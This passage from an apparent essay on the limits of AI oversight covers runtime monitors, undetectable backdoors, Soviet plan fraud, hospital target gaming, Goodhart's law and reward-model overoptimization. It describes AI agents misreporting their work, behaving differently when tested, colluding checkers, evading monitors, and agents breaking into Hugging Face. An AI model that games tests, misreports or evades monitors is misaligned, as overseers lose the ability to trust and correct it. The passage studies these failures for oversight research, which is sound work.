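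Real runs are finite. A checker can always decide whether a program does harm within a fixed number of steps by simulating that many steps, but this can take a very long time. A program can read at most 100 symbols in 100 steps, so the checker could try every possible input of that length. If each symbol is 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion inputs a second, the check would take about 40 trillion years. Better methods can handle many inputs at once, but none is fast for every program.

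If the checker knows the input, it needs only one simulation, although this may take as long as the run itself. Even very small programs can run for a very long time. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a machine with five internal states that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and one with six that takes more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴. A more ordinary problem is that the payroll agent's input includes next week's bug reports and the staff's replies to it, so anyone simulating the agent today can only guess at them.

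### Waiting instead of predicting

The program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture is easy to make safe. The firm can install a filter that blocks any attempt to publish the salaries, so nobody needs to know whether the program will ever try.

Hamlen and colleagues make this point in general, using the example of a rule that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. Deciding in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever do so is equivalent to solving the halting problem. A monitor that runs alongside the program can still enforce the rule by stepping in when the program is about to write there. So a simple monitor can enforce some rules that no advance check can decide, if it can recognise the forbidden act and block it in time.

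A monitor slows the program down as it runs, and it may find a violation only when the program is partway through its work, so somebody has to undo what it has already done. An advance check finds the problem before there is anything to undo.

### What watching and halting can enforce

The argument about Harm therefore limits prediction more than it limits monitoring. A different theorem applies to monitors themselves. The computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and the access controls in operating systems work in this way. They have no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that they can enforce a rule only if it meets three conditions:

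- The rule must judge each run on its own. There must be a test P̂(σ) that is either true or false of a single run σ, and a program obeys the rule if the test is true of all its possible runs.
- A violation must be permanent. If P̂ is false for a partial run, it must also be false for every continuation of that run.
- Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

The second condition is needed because a program may stop at any moment. A monitor therefore can't allow a forbidden state, even if later steps might correct it. Rules that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, and they state that a particular bad thing never happens. The term is technical and has no special connection with danger, so "never print in red" is also a safety property.

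The rule "never send this file outside" is a safety property. In any run that breaks it, the program at some point tries to send the file, and the monitor can halt the program then. Schneider describes a stricter rule of the same kind, which forbids a program to send any message once it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this rule with one bit of memory that records whether the program has read a file. The stricter rule gives more protection but also blocks harmless messages.

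Even this monitor depends on demanding assumptions. Its designers must identify every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be hidden deep inside the system. The program must also be unable to change the monitor's memory. And a monitor that looks only for the file won't stop the payroll agent from reading the salaries and retyping them in an email.

The rule "every request is eventually answered" isn't a safety property. Suppose an employee asks the payroll agent to correct a payslip and hears nothing for a year. The agent might still answer tomorrow, so it hasn't yet broken the rule. The same is true after any finite time, so the monitor can never establish a violation and halt the agent.

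The firm can solve part of this problem by setting a deadline. If the agent must answer within 48 hours, a missed deadline will be visible in the log. But the monitor still can't enforce the deadline, because the 48 hours keep running after it halts the agent. Schneider observes that the monitor could enforce a deadline counted in the program's own steps, since it can halt the program before it reaches the limit. Halting it would keep the agent from breaking the rule, but the employee would still not get an answer.

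Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, build this difference into the theory by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. A mechanism can only observe the passing of time, for example. Similarly, the firm may be able to see what the agent has arranged to happen on another company's servers, but the mechanism can't prevent it.

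A third rule, that the output must reveal nothing about the secret, fails Schneider's first condition. Suppose the secret is whether an employee earns at least £50,000, and two agents each write one word when they finish a task.

| | Salary below £50,000 | Salary of £50,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A writes | done | done |
| Agent B writes | done | finished |

If the employee earns £40,000, both agents write "done" and their records can be identical. Yet anyone who knows how agent B works can tell from its record that the salary is below £50,000, while agent A's record reveals nothing. Agent B would have written something else if the salary had been £50,000 or more, but a monitor that sees only the actual run can't detect this, however intelligent it is.

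Schneider says that in practice, monitors meant to prevent such leaks enforce a stricter rule instead, which again blocks some harmless behaviour. Changing the information a program receives can also help. Hamlen and colleagues consider a folder that contains a file whose existence is secret. No monitor can enforce the rule that a program must behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. But an administrator can rewrite the program so that its listing of the folder always omits the file, without having to decide whether the original program would have leaked anything.

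An overseer who can run a system more than once can also compare the runs. The firm could give copies of an agent different salaries and keep everything else the same. If the outputs differ only when the salary does, there is a leak. If they match, there may still be a leak that depends on a salary or an instruction nobody tried. The requirement that an AI behave the same whether or not someone is testing it also concerns more than one run, so a log of the test alone can't show whether the system meets it. Yampolskiy quotes a comparison with Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only when someone was monitoring them.

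### Can monitoring foresee new capabilities?

Yampolskiy defines monitorability formally but doesn't derive a theorem from the definition to support his thesis that monitoring can't reliably foresee some capabilities. Like the Harm function, the definition requires success in all cases.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to intelligence as well as harm, and conclude that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program is superintelligent. This result, too, has little bearing on what developers can learn about one model by studying it.

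The clearest formal result in Yampolskiy's paper comes from Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who proved that a dishonest developer can plant an undetectable backdoor in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The developer can then use a secret key to change any input slightly and flip the classifier's decision. In the strongest version, even someone who can read all of the classifier's code cannot efficiently distinguish it from one without a backdoor. The developer can do this with a prescribed training method and prescribed data, by controlling only the random numbers used in training.

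This is a serious limit on inspection, especially for anyone who buys a model from a supplier they don't trust. But it concerns backdoors planted on purpose, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces dangerous abilities that no test can find.

The rest of Yampolskiy's case is informal. He argues, for example, that large models have acquired skills, such as programming and chess, that nobody explicitly trained them to have, and that a skill can stay unknown until somebody happens to enter a prompt that brings it out. This is good evidence that developers get surprised. He goes further, writing that "By definition, emergent properties cannot be pre-detected". This makes the conclusion true by definition but leaves open whether any particular dangerous capability is emergent in that sense.

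He also relies on computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them step by step. He doesn't prove that trained neural networks are such systems, or rule out that an overseer could predict the features that matter without predicting every detail. Weather forecasters can't predict the path of each air molecule, but they can often predict rain. His comparison between monitoring AI and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics is only an analogy.

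Other researchers have argued that supposedly sudden abilities already exist in a weaker form in smaller models, where developers could notice them. Yampolskiy replies that this doesn't help with abilities nobody tests for. The reply is fair, but it makes the limit depend partly on how widely developers test, which they can improve. He also responds to the suggestion that a more capable AI could do the monitoring. He argues that people might then lose control of the monitor, and that the monitor and the system it watches could drive each other to become ever more complex. These risks are a reason for caution about such monitors, but they don't prove that the monitors would fail.

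His argument is less useful to someone who needs only modest reliability, because he doesn't estimate how often predictions would fail or how dangerous the missed capabilities would be. A firm can't use it to work out whether a monitor could catch 95% of harmful commands. He also claims that more advanced agents can monitor less advanced ones but not the reverse. This is too strong as a general claim, since some problems are hard to solve but have answers that are easy to check. Computer scientists have also designed interactive proofs in which a weak checker can test the claims of a much more powerful machine.

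## What happened when central offices tried to run complex systems by accounts and targets?

The theorems about what a program can decide hold even when nobody is trying to mislead the overseer. In practice, overseers often rely on reports from the people they oversee, who may lose money or their jobs if the reports look bad. The planned economies of the twentieth century are the largest example. Central offices collected figures from factories and farms, set targets and compared the two. In 1920, eight years before the Soviet Union began its first five-year plan, economists were already arguing about whether this could work.

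### The calculation debate

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state couldn't find the most effective use of its resources. Shoppers would still buy consumer goods with money, so those goods could have prices. But the state would own all the land, machines and raw materials, so nobody would trade them and they would have no prices that reflected how scarce they were.

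One of his examples is choosing a route for a new railway. Suppose one route takes 50,000 tonnes of steel and two million hours of work, and another takes 30,000 tonnes and three million hours. The first route uses 20,000 more tonnes of steel but saves a million hours, so it is cheaper only if a tonne of steel is worth less than 50 hours of work. Even planners who know every quantity exactly can't choose between the routes without knowing how much work a tonne of steel is worth, which market prices would tell them.

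The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) that planners could have prices without a market in machines and materials. In his scheme, as Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* explains, the government would own the major industries and a central planning board would set the prices. Managers would treat these prices as fixed, choose the cheapest way to produce, and expand until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise a good's price if it ran short and lower it if stocks piled up. This is a simple monitoring system, much like a thermostat, because the board needs only one signal for each good.

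In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that planning would be only a problem of logic if the planner had all the relevant information, but that nobody ever has it, because much of it is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle this week. Central statistics leave out such facts because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that the planner must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

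That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices convey this with very little information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, most without ever learning why. He compared them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. This is one of the best-known arguments for relying on a few simple numbers, and it comes from the best-known critic of central planning. But his manufacturers use the price only to adjust their own businesses, which they know at first hand, and not to judge whether the whole economy is working properly.

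A central planner may face three separate difficulties: too much to compute, knowledge that nobody can write down, and false reports from people who benefit from them. C4SS, a market-anarchist think tank, notes that people often conflate the knowledge problem with the computational one. The three difficulties need different remedies. A faster computer reduces only the first, and even a planner with unlimited computing power and perfect reporting forms could still be lied to.

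### Material balances and output targets

The Soviet Union planned mainly in physical quantities and didn't adopt Lange's scheme. For each important product, its planning committee, Gosplan, drew up a material balance, a table comparing expected supply (production, imports and stocks) with expected uses. If uses exceeded supply, planners had to find more of the product or give somebody less.

Any such correction upsets other balances. Suppose that a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, that a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel, and that the government wants an extra 1,000 tonnes of steel for bridges. The steelworks then need 500 more tonnes of coal, the mines need 50 more tonnes of steel to dig it, the steelworks need 25 more tonnes of coal to make that steel, and so on. In total, the economy must produce about 1,053 more tonnes of steel and 526 more tonnes of coal.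 In general, if x is the list of total outputs, d the list of final demands, and A the table of how much of each product it takes to make one unit of every other, then x = Ax + d, which gives x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix.

With two products, a clerk can do this on paper. Gosplan's balances covered roughly two thousand groups of products, and its staff worked them out by hand, usually stopping after a few rounds of corrections. The blog essay *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016) calls the result "Kind of a trainwreck". It also quotes a researcher's complaint, from a 1973 book on Soviet planning, that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% on modelling.

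Factories then received targets, usually for gross output in tonnes or roubles. A target in tonnes rewards weight, and Khrushchev complained publicly that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of English hospitals that draws on Soviet experience, calls this an output distortion and describes two other problems that don't depend on the choice of unit.

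Planners based each year's target on the previous year's result, so a director who could produce 125% of the plan had good reason to stop at 105%. If he showed what the factory could do, he would have to do it again the next year, even if the coal arrived late. This is called the ratchet effect. Setting a single target for everyone creates a different problem, the threshold effect, because it encourages the best performers to slip back towards the target. Planners could weaken the threshold effect by setting each factory's target from its own past results, but this made the ratchet effect worse.

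Planners therefore learned little from the reported figures about what a factory could produce, since a director who truthfully reported 105% was still hiding the other 20%.

### What the archives show about false reports

Soviet managers also lied outright, adding fictional goods, known in Russian as *pripiski*, to their reports of plan fulfilment. Harrison (2010) studied the practice in *Forging Success*, using court records and files of the Communist Party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. A factory director could lose a bonus worth 20–50% of his basic salary if monthly output fell one percentage point short of the plan.

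The control commission looked into 101 complaints of plan fraud between 1943 and 1962 and considered 88 of them proven. Fraud covered an average of 22% of the plan in the 29 investigations with a figure, and 25% in ten trials from a crackdown in 1946–47. The frauds in the party investigations lasted seven to eight months on average.

A tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported on 31 August 1943 that it had met its August plan, but it didn't finish the August tanks until 15 September. It was late with the September tanks too. The regional party secretary found out and told the director to catch up quietly. On 2 October the factory reported meeting 100.3% of its September plan, and four days later the minister congratulated it on winning third prize in a national competition. The workers knew they hadn't earned a prize and began to grumble, which is probably how the scheme came to light.

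Other schemes needed the buyer's help. In the autumn of 1960, officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine gave farms receipts for 2,000 tonnes of potatoes they were supposed to store until spring. The state paid the farms 340 roubles a tonne. By spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms "bought them back" at the retail price of 700 roubles. The accounts showed that the farms had delivered their potatoes and the purchasing office had resold them at the proper margin. The farms had lost 720,000 roubles, and the industrial towns of eastern Ukraine didn't get the potatoes. A monitor that compared the two sets of accounts would have found that they agreed.

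Superiors often joined in the deception, because their own careers depended on the same figures. In Riazan province, the party leader Aleksei Larionov promised huge increases in meat deliveries as part of Khrushchev's campaign to match American meat consumption. Khrushchev endorsed the promises and other regions copied them. Officials slaughtered breeding stock, counted future deliveries as already made, and bought meat from neighbouring provinces that had already sold it to the state. The scheme collapsed in early 1961 and Larionov killed himself. The control commission later apologised for failing to collate the warnings it had received about such deception or report them to the party leadership.

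Harrison describes monitoring in this system as intrusive but ineffective. Four out of five proven party cases ended in a transfer to another post or something milder, and investigators considered prosecution in only one in seven. He suggests that punishment was light because experienced managers were scarce and because a fraud might be hiding a mistake in the plan that the leadership didn't want to admit.

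We can't tell from 88 cases how common fraud was in a country with tens of thousands of enterprises. Harrison thinks that small frauds were everywhere and that the files show only a tiny part of them. If there were 17 minor frauds for every major one, and investigators heard of a third of the major ones, he calculates that about one minor fraud in a thousand would have reached the files. This is a rough illustration, because the 17-to-1 ratio comes from surveys of misconduct among scientists. He has more direct evidence that detection depended on the size of the group. The files contain many frauds by one or two people and several by very large groups, but fewer by medium-sized groups than one would expect. He infers that medium-sized groups were the best at avoiding detection, because they were large enough for members to vouch for one another and small enough to stay loyal.

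Fraud doesn't necessarily distort growth rates, because if every factory overstates its output by 5% every year, the growth rate stays the same. Harrison concludes that plan fraud probably didn't bias long-run growth figures much, although it may have distorted particular years. But the official figures were still badly wrong. In 1987 the economist Grigory Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin published a recalculation in the magazine *Novy Mir*. Official statistics showed that national income had grown about ninetyfold between 1928 and 1985, or about 8% a year. Khanin and Selyunin put the increase at six or seven times, or a little over 3% a year. Much of the gap came from hidden inflation, which could make the total wrong even if every factory's return was accurate. Factories introduced slightly altered products at higher prices, and statisticians recorded the higher prices as higher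 output.

The largest known case of false reporting came later, in Uzbekistan, where the republic's leaders had promised Moscow ever larger cotton harvests. Soviet investigators concluded that between 1979 and 1983 officials had reported at least five million tonnes of raw cotton that did not exist, about a million of the roughly six million tonnes reported each year. The state paid some three billion roubles for it. Farms, gins and ministries had all signed for the cotton, and Moscow had very little independent evidence to check their documents against.

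### Could better computers have fixed the plan?

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich devised linear programming while helping a plywood trust divide work among its machines. The method finds the plan that maximises some total, such as output in fixed proportions, without using more of any resource than is available. It also calculates a value for each scarce resource. If one more hour on a peeling machine would let the trust make three more sheets, the hour is worth three sheets. This partly answers Mises, because these values are the exchange rates that he thought only a market could provide.

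Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist in Kyiv, wanted to connect the whole Soviet economy to a computer network. His proposal had a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local ones. Ministries fought over who would control it, and in 1970 the leadership declined to fund the full network. Ministries built their own computer systems instead, so nobody found out how the full network would have performed.

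The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), estimated how long it would take to calculate a plan for the Soviet economy. With the best general methods, the time grows roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5. Good commercial software could solve a problem with about 12 million variables in a few minutes, which he generously cut to one second. The Soviet economy had around 12 million distinct products, but a plan also has to distinguish the same product in different places, which brings the number of variables to about 12 billion. That is a thousand times as many, so the calculation would take 1000³·⁵ seconds, or about a thousand years.

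That estimate depends heavily on the methods and machines available. The mathematician Martin Grötschel found that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, 43 million times faster. Planners could also reduce the computation by accepting an approximate answer, or by using the fact that most products require only a few others as inputs. The economists Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argue that central planning is now computationally feasible, which Shalizi disputes. The objection that planning takes too much computation is therefore the weakest of the three, or at least the one most likely to weaken with time.

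Linear programming doesn't solve the other two problems. Somebody must first decide what the plan should maximise, and the figures for how much coal each steelworks needs have to come from the steelworks. A director who wants a comfortable reserve will ask for too much, and the computer will then find the best plan for the inflated figures instead of the real ones.

### Cybersyn

In 1971 Salvador Allende's government in Chile was nationalising companies faster than it could learn to manage them. One of its officials, Fernando Flores, invited the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer to help. Beer designed his project, Cybersyn, to let factories run themselves and report only the problems they couldn't solve to the government, rather than to calculate a complete plan for them. It was therefore much closer to simple monitoring than Gosplan was.

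Factories sent a few figures a day, such as output, stocks of materials and absenteeism, over a telex network to a computer in the capital. Beer compared what a process was doing (actuality) with what it could do with its existing resources (capability) and what it could do after feasible improvements (potentiality). If these were 80, 100 and 125 tonnes a day, productivity would be 80/100 = 0.8, latency 100/125 = 0.8 and overall performance 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Using ratios made it possible to compare a cement works with a textile mill.

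A statistical program then compared each new figure with the earlier ones. It estimated whether the change was ordinary noise, a single odd reading, a lasting jump or the start of a trend, and passed on only the unusual cases. Each alert went first to the factory, and went up to the next level of management only if the factory didn't fix the problem within an agreed time. In Ashby's terms, this left most disturbances to local regulators and kept the centre's limited capacity for the rest.

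In October 1972 truck owners went on strike and threatened to stop the supply of food and fuel. The government used the telex network to find out where there were shortages, which roads were open and which trucks were still running. Staff handled about 2,000 messages a day, and Beer's colleagues believed that the network had helped the government survive. It probably did help, but Allende also brought military officers into his cabinet before the strike ended. The useful part of the network was fast communication between people reporting what they could see, and the strike didn't test the statistical filter.

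Nobody tested Cybersyn properly afterwards either. The historian Eden Medina reports in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006) that by May 1973 the project included about 27% of the nationalised firms, at least to some degree, and that these firms earned half of the sector's revenue. The team built a prototype operations room but never ran the economy from it. The coup of September 1973 ended the project, so there are almost no results to judge the design by. It didn't run for long enough to show whether managers would have learned to send figures that the filter would classify as normal.

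### Targets in English hospitals

English health care provides better evidence on targets, because researchers can compare it with health care in places that didn't use them. From 2001 the government published a rating of zero to three stars for each hospital and ambulance trust (a local organisation within the National Health Service). The rating depended mostly on a few key targets, and managers of trusts that did badly risked public embarrassment and dismissal. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror" and compare it with the Soviet one.

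| Target | Reported improvement | Evidence of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients to spend no more than four hours in the department | Share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Some patients waited in ambulances outside; some hospitals cancelled operations or added staff while the count was on |
| Ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes | Some trusts managed only 40% in 1999–2000; the worst reached nearly 70% in 2002–03 | A third of trusts had "corrected" their response times |
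| Nobody to wait over twelve months for planned admission | Almost nobody in England by March 2003 | Spot checks found deliberate misreporting at 3 of 41 trusts |

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had the same kind of health service as England but no star ratings. In March 2003, 10%, 16% and 22% of their patients, respectively, had been waiting for more than a year. Deliberate misreporting at 3 of 41 trusts seems too little to explain the gap with England, so much of England's improvement was probably real. But Bevan and Hood say nobody knows how much, because no one systematically audited the figures. They call this the "audit hole" and suspect that ministers who wanted good results had little reason to look for bad data.

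Where independent figures existed, they showed worse performance than the official ones. In 2004–05 official statistics showed that 96% of emergency patients left the department within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Patients may not remember their waiting times exactly, but it is hard to see why they would nearly all err in the same direction. A plot of ambulance response times showed the gaming more directly. Accurately recorded times should tail off smoothly, but some trusts had a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it.

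One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't count. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The star ratings were unrelated to the clinical quality of adult intensive care.

Bevan and Hood would keep targets, because the alternatives have failed too, but they want independent audits of the data, visits in person, and some randomness in what inspectors check and when. Those being inspected would then be like drivers who know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on. Their example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. Statistical monitoring of deaths, applied to the historical data, would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought someone suspected him. They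 argue that if he had known the monitoring threshold, he would probably have stayed below it, while innocent doctors with many elderly patients came under suspicion.

### What planning did achieve

The Soviet system worked well enough to industrialise a poor country, defeat Germany and rebuild afterwards, as Bevan and Hood acknowledge, but it caused enormous human suffering. Planning is easiest when one goal matters far more than the rest, because officials can direct materials to it, leave other sectors short, and check the result by counting output such as tanks. Even the Cheliabinsk factory that falsified its reports to seem more punctual did build the tanks it owed, about two weeks late.

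Large companies also plan. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that managers move staff between departments by order, not through a market, and asked why firms exist if markets coordinate so well. A big supermarket chain today plans the movement of more goods than many countries once produced. But it buys and sells at market prices, so it has the exchange rates Mises worried planners would lack, and it can go bankrupt if its plans are bad. Its tills also record each sale automatically, so head office doesn't have to ask shop managers what they sold.

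Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in their history of the calculation debate, note that the collapse of communism discredited central planning for more than a generation. We can't tell from the collapse which of the three difficulties was most responsible. The evidence from the archives and the English hospitals is more specific, and most of it concerns missing knowledge and false reports rather than slow arithmetic.

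### How much of this applies to AI?

Recent writers have applied the debate to AI, often with AI as the planner. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), argues that algorithms have some of the same limits that Hayek saw in planners, because they may lack local knowledge and can't always tell what people want. In AI oversight, by contrast, the human overseer is in Gosplan's position, and the AI system and its developer are in the factory's.

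Gosplan had to decide how much of everything each factory should make and receive. An overseer can let an AI system make most of its decisions and try to prevent only certain outcomes, which for the payroll firm are leaked salaries and wrong payments. Shalizi's thousand years of computing therefore don't apply to this kind of oversight, and the failure of central planning doesn't show that enforcing a few limits on a complex system is impossible.

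The knowledge problem is also smaller, but it remains. Enforcing a rule against sending the salary file outside the firm takes no local knowledge, but enforcing one against wrong payments takes a good deal, since perhaps only one clerk knows that an odd-looking payment in March settles an old dispute. A central monitor would either block that payment or learn to ignore others like it. Hayek would advise letting the clerk decide, which works only while some clerks still know the accounts well enough.

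False reporting is the problem that carries over most directly to AI oversight. Overseers rely heavily on an agent's own account of its work, and governments get much of their information about a model from the company that sells it. Training can reward an agent for a good report, as bonuses rewarded directors, so false reporting can arise even if the agent lacks a director's motives. The Ovruch potato case also shows why a second source helps only if it is independent. If two AI systems check each other's records and both score better when the records match, they may agree for the same reason that the farms and the purchasing office did.

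The Soviet frauds usually came to light through people who could see the result without reading the report. In Cheliabinsk, local officials accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plumbing or heating, and some had no roof. The scandal became public because the residents complained. The payroll firm can similarly check its agent's report against its bank statement. If the agent reports that it paid £1.20 million in wages and the bank statement shows £1.25 million, the firm can see that there is a difference to explain without understanding the agent's code. There is no similar record for checking a claim that a model has no dangerous capabilities, so an outside assessor has to test the model or rely on the developer's word.

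AI overseers have one advantage over Gosplan. A planner couldn't run the same factory twice to see how its reports changed with its targets, but a developer can copy a model and test it under many conditions. This helps only if the model behaves in the tests as it does at work. But AI overseers have less time to act. The agents that broke into Hugging Face finished within three days, whereas the frauds in Harrison's party files went on for seven or eight months on average, and the Soviet state could usually absorb the loss.

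## Why do measures lose their meaning, and how have those used on AI held up?

A figure can be accurate and still stop meaning what it used to. Even when a Soviet factory director or an English hospital manager met a target honestly, the people who set it could misjudge how well the factory or hospital was working. In the 1970s, an economist and a psychologist each drew a general rule from this kind of experience.

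### What Goodhart and Campbell claimed

The economist Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when central banks began to set targets for the money supply. They had noticed that the amount of money in an economy moved fairly steadily with incomes and interest rates, and they hoped to reduce inflation by controlling the money supply. In his account, which a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart says he would have expected these relationships to weaken somewhat after the oil shock and property crash of 1973–74. But they seemed to break down most severely for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked, as a humorous aside, that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

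The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is someone else's later paraphrase. It is stronger than the original, because Goodhart described only a tendency, which allows for measures that get worse slowly or only a little.

Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, made the broader argument that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, which paid a company according to how much pupils' test scores improved. The company taught the pupils answers to questions from the test. This made the scores a poor measure of what the pupils knew, and it took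 up lessons in which they could have learned the subject.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which measures lose their meaning: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each can arise when someone uses a metric to pursue a goal, for example by accepting only options that score above a threshold.

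Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. Suppose a firm tests many agents, and each agent's score is its true quality plus a random error. Both have an average of zero, follow a normal distribution and are equally variable. If an agent scores 4, its expected quality is only 2, because on average half of a high score comes from quality and half from luck. In general:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

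If the variance of the noise were a third of the variance of quality, the expected quality would be 3. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four mechanisms, since no inexact metric can avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, describes it as the easiest to beat. Its example is a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. The tallest players will usually be worse than their height suggests, but a team that knows how closely height and skill are related can allow for this. The agent with the highest score is also still the best choice if the firm has no other information.

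That last point depends on the type of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage depends on the tails of the error's distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when pushing the metric too far is useless for the goal, and a strong one when it is harmful. A firm might rank 1,000 agents by the number of bugs they fix. The count is accurate to within a few bugs for 999 of them, but a faulty counter adds 10,000 to the last agent's total. Any search for the highest score will choose this agent, which is probably no better than average. If the extra 10,000 came from the agent flooding the bug tracker with fake reports, the search will have chosen a harmful agent.

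Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system outside the range in which people observed the relationship between metric and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that measures wind speed accurately up to its design limit and reads too low beyond it. Similarly, if true quality is m − 0.05m², where m is the metric, then quality is 1.8 when the metric is 2. Someone who has seen only values up to 2 could easily think that the two were the same, but quality peaks at 5 when the metric is 10 and falls to zero when the metric is 20.

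In causal Goodhart, the overseer's intervention breaks the relationship between the measure and the goal. Wind speed predicts how much power a windmill will produce, but many windmills in one place can slow the wind enough to make the prediction wrong. A teacher who changes the marks on a test raises the metric without affecting what anyone has learned.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. In the usual story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The other party can also act before the overseer does, by arranging for the options that serve its own purposes to score highly.

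The mechanisms often occur together, but fixing one may do nothing to fix another. More data would reduce the noise in a count of dead cobras, but it wouldn't stop people from breeding cobras.

### Effort follows the reward

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. If the tasks compete for the employee's effort, a stronger reward for the well-measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. They concluded that a fixed wage can be better than one with a bonus, even when the employer can measure one task accurately.

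A teacher might divide 40 hours between basic skills, which a test measures, and reasoning, which it doesn't. Pupils need both, so we can model the value of the teaching as the product of the hours spent on each. An even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. If the teacher instead spends 35 hours on basic skills and five on reasoning to earn a bonus for test results, the time spent on basic skills rises by 75%. The value falls to 35 × 5 = 175, even though the test is accurate and the teacher hasn't lied to anyone.

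An AI company whose reputation depends on coding scores has a similar reason to move staff and computing time away from qualities that no well-known test covers, such as whether an agent admits failure. The argument is weaker when work on one task helps with another. For instance, practicing the problems in a coding test probably makes a model better at coding in general.

Volkswagen went much further and programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software fully switched on the pollution controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. One car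 that had passed in the laboratory exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times on the road. A more precise laboratory test would not have revealed this, because the laboratory readings were correct.

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco apply the Volkswagen case to AI. A developer could deliberately build a model that behaves differently in tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars, but a model can also come to do this without anyone intending it. AI models sometimes recognise tests. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated checks.

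Gasser and colleagues argue that AI is unusual because models adapt directly to evaluations, but they overstate how direct the connection is. Taking a test doesn't normally change a model's weights. The score affects the model only if the developer trains on it or uses it to choose between versions, so a developer can weaken the connection by not using some tests for either purpose.

### What happens when training pursues a score

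This connection is strongest in reward models. To build one, a developer asks people which of two answers they prefer and trains a network to predict their choices. The developer then trains a language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, using those scores as a proxy for people's preferences.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimize such a proxy. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then increased the proxy's score in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest, while reinforcement learning changes the language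 model itself.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. The gold score R, which stands for true quality, followed these curves:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
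- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α represents the initial benefit of optimisation, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors overtake it. Both depend on the proxy. The first curve has the same shape as the extremal Goodhart example above. It peaks at d = α/2β and then falls.

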